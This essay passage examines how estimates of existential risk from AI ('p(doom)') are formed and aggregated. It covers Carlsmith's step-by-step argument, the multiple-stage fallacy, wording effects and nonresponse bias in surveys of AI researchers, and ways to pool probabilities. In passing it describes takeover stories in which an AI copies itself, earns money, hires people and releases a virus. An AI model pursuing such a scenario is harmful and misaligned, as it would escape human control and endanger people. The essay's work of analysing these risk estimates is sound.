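The steps are more useful for finding where people disagree. Several reviewers assigned their own probabilities to the same steps. The philosopher Christian Tarsney got a total of 3.5%, close to Carlsmith's, although he was more hopeful about step 4 and less hopeful about step 3. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, got 0.00002%, mainly because he gave step 3 a probability of 0.1% and step 5 a probability of 0.5%. Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, put the total above 77%, more than three million times as high as Thorstad's.

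Thorstad's low figures come from his doubt about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Many arguments for AI risk depend on this idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines its leading defences and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for those arguments to work. Someone who wants to change Thorstad's mind could not tell from his overall estimate alone that this is the claim to defend.

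### Do long chains push the answer down?

Yudkowsky thinks the whole method is a trap, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists the stages that must come before some outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and finds the outcome very unlikely. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning it at about 2%. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

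Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people fail to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is either hard or easy to control, with even odds, and that a catastrophe needs three steps. Each step has an 80% chance if AI is hard to control and a 20% chance if it is easy. Before anything has happened, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

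½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.26.

If the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get 68% and the third 76%. Carlsmith made his probabilities conditional, but people can still fail to update enough on the earlier steps. Yudkowsky argues that people who imagine a surprising event change their minds much less than people who watch it happen. Someone at Carlsmith's step 5 has to imagine a world in which companies have already let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, and judge that world's chances of recovery without relying too much on how careful people are in the actual world.

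A second complaint is that people overlook other routes to the same outcome. A third is that they avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, so adding steps lowers the final estimate. Someone who says "80%" for anything she thinks likely will get 51% with three steps, 26% with six and 7% with twelve. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that even at 99% each, ten additional conditions cut an estimate by about a tenth. The same commenter merged Carlsmith's last three steps into one. Carlsmith's figures for those steps multiply to about 25%, and a person who judged them together might well have given a higher number.

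Yudkowsky had called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an "egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He wrote that his probabilities had been conditional and that he knew of no other route to revival nearly as likely as his main one. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and that his first version contained too many vague "other" ways to fail. But he argued that listing the steps makes people think about each one and helps counter the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go smoothly.

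Kaufman also observed that businesses routinely predict how many people will buy something by multiplying the probabilities of each step. But businesses can count how many visitors complete each step, and nobody can do that for AI takeovers. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a reader quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters constantly broke questions into steps. This is one person's recollection, but those forecasters had measured records. Yudkowsky's evidence against the method is one failed prediction, which he chose when he already knew how it was turning out. His post gives good reasons to check a long chain carefully, but it does not show that such chains usually mislead.

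The direction of the error also depends on how a person sets up the question. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Soares lists conditions that would each be enough to cause one. Suppose humanity has to avoid six independent failures, and a person gives it an 80% chance of avoiding each. Its chance of avoiding them all is 26%, so her p(doom) is 74%. If she had instead given 80% to each of six independent steps that are all needed for doom, her p(doom) would have been 26%. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raised a related concern that asking how a catastrophe might come about, rather than how humanity might reach lasting safety, could bias Carlsmith and his readers towards low estimates.

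Carlsmith anticipated much of this. In an appendix, he rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also wrote versions that estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. The agreement is weak evidence because, as he admits, he tried to keep his answers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. A better test would give each version to people who hadn't seen the others.

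### Does a vivid story push it up?

People who judge the catastrophe as a whole can make the opposite mistake. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

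Stories about AI takeover might work on readers in the same way. When a story has an AI copy itself to other computers, earn money, hire people and release a virus, readers can see how each event leads to the next, but each added event makes the full sequence less likely. The idea that such stories have raised many people's p(doom) is conjecture, since the forecasters in the experiment were judging something else. Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

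People who explain their p(doom) with a story usually answer objections to the story by saying that the number covers every route to catastrophe, not only that one. A chess novice, for example, can be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. This answer is fair only if the person has a reason, independent of the story, to expect catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is a good defence against a vivid story, because it makes a person estimate how likely each event in it is. But it also exposes her to the errors that Yudkowsky describes. She can estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, then step by step, and look for the reason if the two answers differ. Carlsmith found this kind of cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful".

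### Giving weight to other people

A person can also draw on other people's estimates. *AI might kill everyone* gives a credence in doom of only a few percent. Its author had heard 30% from David Manley, one of the most capable philosophers he has met. He kept his own figure but took Manley's as a sign that a much higher one was not crazy. Others defer more. When Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, gave a talk called *Will AI end everything?* on how she reached her own estimate, the most common response was that it helped people feel they could think about the question themselves "rather than deferring".

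Hinton gave two estimates in 2024. His inside view was more than 50%, but he said, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." His all-things-considered view was 10 to 20%, which "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

A doctor might do the same. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 50% chance of a rare disease, but four colleagues she considers equally good have seen the same tests and each says 5%. If she gives all five opinions equal weight, the average is 14%. She can truthfully report that her own reading of the tests is 50% and that she would act on 14%, given her colleagues' opinions.

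Hinton's wording leaves some doubt about which number he would act on. "I don't say that" could mean that his colleagues had changed his mind, or only what he was willing to say in public. A year later he gave the same 10 to 20% on the podcast and called it a gut feeling, without mentioning any averaging of opinions. He has also given that range for different events. On the podcast it was the chance of AI wiping us out, while TechSpot quotes him in 2025 giving it as the chance that AI will "take over".

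A minister who can consult only one expert should want that expert's all-things-considered view, because it draws on more than one person's judgement. Someone collecting many opinions should prefer inside views. If Hinton lowered his figure to 10 to 20% to allow for LeCun's opinion, averaging it with LeCun's own figure would count LeCun's opinion twice.

When someone gives weight to other people's views, their estimate also depends on which people they know. Carlsmith wrote that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it. He tried to allow for this but found it difficult. He also thanked Paul Christiano, Hubinger, Soares and Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on earlier stages of his work. Four people whose views on AI risk are widely quoted therefore helped shape his estimate, so the fact that all five are worried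 is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from five separate investigations would be.

### Pressure on the speaker

Some of the pressure to give a number comes from being asked for one. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* transcribes an earlier interview in which the interviewer asked Hinton whether they could put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton replied that it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and would say only that it was "not inconceivable". He has since given numbers many times, usually with a warning that they are guesses.

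A person's estimate may shift towards figures they have already heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

Anchoring is harder to demonstrate in p(doom) estimates. Hinton said in 2025 that he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk on 10 to 20%. One of them might have anchored on the other, both might have judged similar evidence in a similar way, or both might have picked a convenient range for "unlikely but serious". Unlike the number on the wheel, another expert's p(doom) carries some information, so moving towards it may be reasonable. Researchers could learn more by asking people for an estimate before and after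 showing them a randomly chosen expert's figure.

People may also choose a number to show which side they are on. A very low figure could make someone look naive in some circles, and a high one could make them look like a crank in others. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, describes an impression that p(doom) figures circulate in Silicon Valley "a bit like baseball cards". Its writers are campaigners who want people to treat even 5% as an emergency, and they offer no data for this impression.

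Members of the same group should give similar numbers if they use them to signal membership, but they would also do so if they had read the same arguments or had joined because they were already worried. Carlsmith's account is direct testimony that this kind of selection happens, while the evidence for signalling is mostly hearsay. An anonymous questionnaire would remove much of the incentive to impress others, but not the effects of people choosing their own field and friends.

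## How much does the wording of a survey change the answer?

Katja Grace has led four anonymous surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of this Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and after a pilot they offered everyone $50 to take part. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

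Grace and her colleagues knew from earlier rounds that wording affected the answers, so they wrote several versions of many questions and assigned them to respondents at random. The groups who saw different versions should have held similar opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

### Three versions of one question

Three versions of the question about catastrophe asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline. The last column of the table comes from a fuller account of the survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025.

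| Cause and deadline | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The version of the question about loss of control has the highest median, although it covers fewer ways for things to go wrong. For example, it leaves out terrorists who use an obedient AI. Someone who gave 10% to loss of control and 5% to AI advances in general would be contradicting themselves, like a driver who puts her chance of dying in a car accident at 10% and her chance of dying in any accident at 5%.

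Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody actually gave the narrower cause a higher probability than the broader one. But the median for the narrower cause was higher, which should not have happened if everyone would have rated it no more likely than the broader cause.

The doubled median makes the difference look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of a group answers 10% or more. On the question about AI advances, 47% of people did so, compared with 51% on the question about loss of control. Adding a deadline had a slightly larger effect, cutting the share who answered 10% or more from 47% to 41%, but the median stayed at 5%.

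Chance could explain the four-point difference in those shares. It probably does not explain the difference in means, because the probability that two groups of this size with the same opinions would differ by at least 3.2 points is below 1%. The 2022 survey also gave a higher mean for loss of control, 20.5% against 15.7%.

Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to believe, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. Or people may have read "future advanced AI systems" as assuming that powerful AI would exist, and "future AI advances" as leaving open how capable AI would become. If so, people who answered the version about control were estimating a conditional probability, which could be higher without inconsistency.

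Nearly everyone also answered a separate question about the long run. They had to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the extremely bad outcome a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

This version had the lowest mean of the four, although higher answers would have made more sense, since the question assumes very capable AI and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents had to divide their points among five outcomes, so they had to think about good and middling futures, which the other three versions don't mention.

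All four medians still lie between 5% and 10%, and Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three extinction questions as mostly consistent. The differences are small compared with those between David Thorstad's and Nate Soares's estimates, which were more than a millionfold apart even though both used the same six steps.

### What "disempowerment" adds

The three versions also combine extinction with a permanent loss of power that everyone might survive. The word "similarly" leaves each respondent to decide how bad a loss of power must be to count.

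Two researchers could both answer 10%, one meaning 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, and the other meaning the reverse. For each of them, 10% is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction.

Grace chose the broad wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. In the survey's *FAQ*, written for AI Impacts, the research group where she works, she lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main limitations. She sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote in comments about other outcomes, and the AI researchers she hears from often seem more concerned about things other than extinction. She adds that the two words may bring different causes to mind, since "extinction" might make a respondent think of a virus and "disempowerment" of a slow handover of decisions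 to machines.

### Larger effects on questions about timing

Wording made much more difference when the survey asked how soon AI would outperform people. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for there to be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other half gave the probability that this would be possible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so this is a clear framing effect.

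The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs was even larger. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

This comparison is less clean because the questions also differed in other ways. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people considered four jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

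These effects matter for any p(doom) that depends on when advanced AI arrives. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, for example, starts with the probability that certain powerful systems would become possible by 2070. Someone taking a rough figure for that probability from the survey would get more than 50% from the question about tasks and less than 50% from the question about jobs.

All of these answers date from October 2023. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked the Effective Altruism Forum for something newer in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that her 2024 results "should be out soon". In her FAQ, written after the journal article came out, she still describes them as coming soon, and they do not appear to have been released since.

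### One in 50, or one in 30 million

The largest known wording effect comes from a survey of the public. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues ran it alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various disasters. When they asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%, or 1 in 50.

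In a follow-up, Karger and colleagues gave graduates from the same sample a list of ten events with their odds. For example, a fair coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills 1 person in 300,000, and 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. The graduates then filled in X in "1 in X" for each catastrophe. Their median for extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than in the original survey.

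Karger and colleagues changed the response format and added examples at the same time. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to test each format with and without examples.

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1 in 50 | Not tried |
| "1 in X" | Not tried | 1 in 30 million |

The examples might explain most of the difference. Numbers such as 10 million could have served as anchors, like the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, and the graduates' answer was not far beyond the most extreme example in their instructions.

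The response format could also matter by itself. People usually see percentages in election and weather forecasts, where most lie between 5 and 95, and hear "one in a million" in talk about lotteries. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might pick whatever number sounds very unlikely in the format they are given. To many people, 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds rather high, though they are the same probability.

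Grace's respondents also answered in percentages, so their 5% could be open to the same doubt. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, she gives several reasons to think this is not a big problem. A researcher who put the risk at 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny numbers. People who have thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI have probably come across other rare events, yet they give somewhat higher figures than people who have thought about it less. Finally, nobody has shown that people answer more accurately after seeing examples of rare events.

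Her argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because it would apply equally to the graduates. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5%, a figure she thinks a believer in tiny risks would not choose, yet it still fell to 1 in 15 million. The comparison with people who have thought more about AI does not settle much either, because worry may have led them to think about it in the first place, as Grace and her colleagues acknowledge elsewhere.

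Her point about accuracy is harder to answer. A probability of 1 in 30 million would make extinction by AI a hundred times less likely than a given person's death by lightning, while 2% would make it 6,000 times more likely. Some graduates would probably have rejected both comparisons if they had seen them side by side. The experiment suggests that many of them had no settled estimate. It does not show that the lower figure was closer to what they believed.

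The graduates' relative judgements were much more stable. Their median for AI was two fifths of their median for extinction from all causes when they answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. The survey suggests that graduates saw AI as a large part of whatever extinction risk there is, but it doesn't establish how large that risk is.

The effect is probably weaker on AI researchers, because they are more used to probabilities and some had firm views before they saw the survey. But even a much weaker effect could matter. If odds and examples lowered their answers by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, a median of 5% would become about 1 in 12,000.

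Grace knew of no replication when she wrote her FAQ, and nobody appears to have published one with AI researchers. Her survey would be a good place to try one, since it already randomly assigns different versions to thousands of these researchers.

### Who answers

Of the researchers with working addresses, 85% did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey's figures would be too high.

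Grace tried to prevent this by describing the survey's subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. She also points to respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole group. The median was 9% among people who had thought about the subject a lot.

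Grace and colleagues also compared public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, but their median answer was the same as academics'. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who took their first degree there had a median of 10%, against 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. More replies from Asia would therefore have raised the overall figure or left it unchanged.

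However, there is also evidence that people's opinions affect whether they take part. The invitations named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so curious recipients could work out what the survey would ask about. Grace thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a handful have written to check that their colleagues had been invited. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined for their reasons, and two of the twelve who answered wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

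A fairly small nonresponse bias would change the best-known result. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of the people who did not reply would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. Respondents themselves differed by this much, since the share was also 48% among those who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

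The bias would have to be much larger to support the conclusion that few AI researchers take the danger seriously. Even if only 25% of those who did not reply put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, about 30% of everyone invited would still put it that high.

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much the figure can vary between samples. They put a similar question to researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 people took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

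### Asking people who work on the problem

People who work on existential risk professionally give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%.

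The summit's question did not mention AI, so the attendees' figure is not directly comparable with the AI researchers' estimate, which is a fifth as large. Attendees could count a nuclear war or an engineered plague, and one said most of their own estimate came from disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Attendees also disagreed about the meaning of disempowerment. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but said such a future might not be bad.

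Who took part probably explains much of the remaining difference. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to build a career on it and is unlikely to be invited. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, and that some widely read memos at the event promoted those ideas. An organiser accepted that this was a selected group but doubted that the memos had swayed many answers.

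The summit's 25% is therefore useful for learning what this group believes, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a better-informed version of the researchers' 5%.

### Asking about harm in the next five years

Experts can give high probabilities of "catastrophe" without thinking that humanity is likely to end. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from fraud to weapons. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

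For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina's losses would have met the financial threshold. By contrast, forecasting studies require more than 800 million deaths for a global catastrophe.

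Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. False information, which few people would list as a way humanity might end, got 12.8%. These figures are compatible with a much lower probability of extinction, because catastrophic harm is a much milder event.

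A different threshold could have greatly changed the results of Saeri and colleagues' survey. They first planned to call any financial loss above $10 billion catastrophic, but learned during testing that some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert could have given those risks a probability close to 100% under that definition, so the team raised the threshold to $100 billion.

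When experts divide points among levels of harm, their answers show how likely they think each outcome short of catastrophe is, which a single p(doom) omits. An expert who gives 20 points to catastrophe and 80 to negligible harm expects a very different future from one who gives 20 to catastrophe and 80 to severe harm.

The format may also influence the answers. An expert with no idea what to expect might divide the points equally among the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest averages in the study. But Grace's question with five outcomes produced lower answers than her direct questions about extinction, so a list of options does not always raise the estimate for the worst one. Saeri and colleagues used five levels throughout, and a version with three or seven would have shown how much the number of levels matters.

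The researchers recruited partly through colleagues' recommendations and a public self-nomination form, and they concede that such volunteers may be more worried than experts in general. They also suggest that people may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in, but their data contain at least one apparent exception. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth out of 24 when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity.

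## How are many answers turned into one figure?

In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a headline could report the risk as either 5% or 16%. Neither figure shows how widely the answers varied. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the survey data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

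The high answers account for the gap between the mean and the median. Half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so they added at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half added at least 13.7 points, so their answers averaged at least 27%. The top twentieth, who all gave 70% or more, added at least 3.5 points.

The median is the middle researcher's answer. It would still be 5% if everyone above the middle had answered 90%, so it shows what a typical researcher thinks but not how high the answers above it are. The mean depends on the size of every answer. Someone who trusted all the researchers equally and had no idea which of them was right could reasonably adopt the mean as their own probability.

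The mean and median are equal when answers are distributed symmetrically. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% and a median between 40% and 60% for an audience at Harvard University. These similar figures don't show consensus, because an audience split evenly between 5% and 95%, with one person at 50%, would produce nearly the same mean and median.

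### Pooling probabilities and pooling odds

Forecasters call the combining of several people's probabilities pooling. Linear pooling takes the ordinary mean of n probabilities:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The main alternative works with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds, takes the nth root to get their geometric mean, and turns the result back into a probability:

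O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O / (1 + O).

This gives the same answer as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The method is usually called logarithmic pooling, as in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Their mean is 19.2% and their median is 5%. Their odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/4 and 7/3, which have a geometric mean of about 0.05, or a probability of 4.8%. The table shows what happens when one person changes their answer.

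| Answers | Mean | Median | Pooled odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 19.2% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 70% becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 19.2% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 19.2% | 5% | 0% |

If the most optimistic of the five people changes their answer from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean barely changes, but the pooled odds fall by three quarters. If one person answers zero, the pooled odds are zero whatever the other four think. Some of Grace's respondents answered 0% and others answered 100%, which corresponds to infinite odds. The geometric mean of all the respondents' odds is therefore undefined unless an analyst first changes or removes those answers, and the result then depends on how the analyst does this.

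Pooling odds can also give different results depending on how an analyst divides the outcomes. Suppose again that two researchers both answer 10%, but one means 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, and the other means the reverse. Pooling their totals gives 10%. But if the analyst pools extinction, disempowerment and neither as three separate outcomes, then rescales the results to sum to 100%, the two catastrophes total only 6.25%. Linear pooling gives 10% either way.

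### When each method makes sense

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. A government that could pay 5 units to prevent a loss of 100 should do so if the chance is 5.5%, but not if it is 3.2%.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same pair of experts to argue for the mean. If one of them is right and you have no idea which, the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Your own probability should then be halfway between the two.

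The mean also works well if the experts have watched separate samples of the same process. Suppose one has seen a biased coin land heads once in 100 tosses, and the other has seen ten heads in another 100. Together they have seen 11 heads in 200 tosses, which is again 5.5%. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, explain that the mean is usually close to the right answer in cases like this if the samples are large and equal in size.

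But experts may have different evidence about a single event. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, a coin is tossed twice. One person sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. If they initially agreed on the probabilities of the four possible sequences, geometric pooling correctly gives 100% to heads followed by tails, while the mean gives it only a third. The zeros are useful here because each person has ruled out two sequences. A researcher who writes 0% for extinction probably hasn't ruled it out and just thinks it very unlikely.

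Pettigrew and Weisberg add that people who can report a probability for every sequence might as well report what they saw. Likewise, two AI experts who explain their reasons tell a listener more than any formula can recover from their probabilities.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence. Because it doesn't add the evidence up, even this method can understate what a group knows. Some forecasters therefore move the pooled figure closer to 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites findings that the mean forecast is, on average, not extreme enough for yes-or-no events. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), extremizing slightly is more likely to help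 than to hurt.

For AI catastrophe, it isn't clear whether to adjust the combined estimate up or down. Suppose two experts started at 50%, and separate evidence brought each down to 10%. Their combined evidence would support about 1%. If they had started at 1%, and separate evidence had raised each to 10%, their combined evidence would support 55%. Nobody knows where most experts started, and adding up their evidence would count the arguments they share several times.

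### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can compare these methods on questions whose answers are now known. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions and found that pooled odds beat both the mean and the median. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites their work as evidence that logarithmic pooling performs very well on real data.

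A later comparison used 847 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With extra weight on recent forecasts, the average squared error was 0.116 for pooled odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean, where lower is better. Without that weighting, the errors rose to 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of formula.

The median forecast also did well on the resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that it was more accurate than individual participants by about one standard deviation, a large improvement.

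There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to extinction. The Metaculus comparison covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%, where the methods often give similar results, so it could not test whether an answer of one in a million should get the heavy weight that pooling odds would give it. Participants in forecasting contests also get regular feedback on their mistakes, but no one has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction.

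Averaging reduces errors only when they differ from person to person, so that guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low. If the wording of a question pushes everyone's answer upwards, averaging a thousand answers does not correct the error. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but they take the wording effects in their survey as a sign that even the averages may not be a reliable guide.

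### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average made a sixfold difference in one much-discussed estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, whose background is in health economics, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Joseph Carlsmith's chain.

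Bates then had a computer choose one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or more. Pooling their odds gave 1.6%, but their mean was 9.65%.

Many forecasts were low because one low answer pulls down the whole product, and a high answer elsewhere cannot make up for it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If one of them falls to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product is 1.3%.

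Several readers objected that pooling odds was the wrong way to summarise uncertainty inside one model. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 3% and an even chance that it is 33%. Her probability of catastrophe is the mean, 18%, but pooling the odds would give 11%. One reader pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so the total could not be as low as 1.6%.

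Bates, who weakly preferred pooled odds, replied that both averages were reasonable summaries but that the spread of results mattered more than either. Someone who learns that their house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year might only insure it. If they then learn that the risk is 50% with one electrician's wiring and 1% with anyone else's, they should find out who wired the house. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to investigate whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

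This is good advice, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. An owner who has to buy insurance before finding out about the wiring should still use 10%. Pooling the odds would give about 2%, and an insurer who set premiums on that basis would collect too little to cover its claims.

The spread also depends on mixing different people's answers, which is questionable. If an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 99%, their own totals are one in a million and 94%. But most random mixtures of their answers fall between about 0.01% and 1%, a range that contains neither total. In reply to questions, Bates calculated what happens when each person's answers are kept together.

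| Forecasts pooled | Mean | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers, multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Random mixtures of different people's answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halved the mean but had less effect on the pooled odds, which were already low. Yet when respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their pooled odds came to 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying their estimates for each step. Bates thinks intuition misleads people about long chains, so their direct answers are too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of such chains suggests that the error is in the steps. The survey results don't show who is right, but this group clearly didn't believe the risk was 1.6% when asked directly.

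### What a single figure hides

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction by AI before 2100, and their median answer was 0.38%. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The lower half of the answers clumps beside zero on an ordinary chart but spreads out on a logarithmic one, where each step is a factor of ten.

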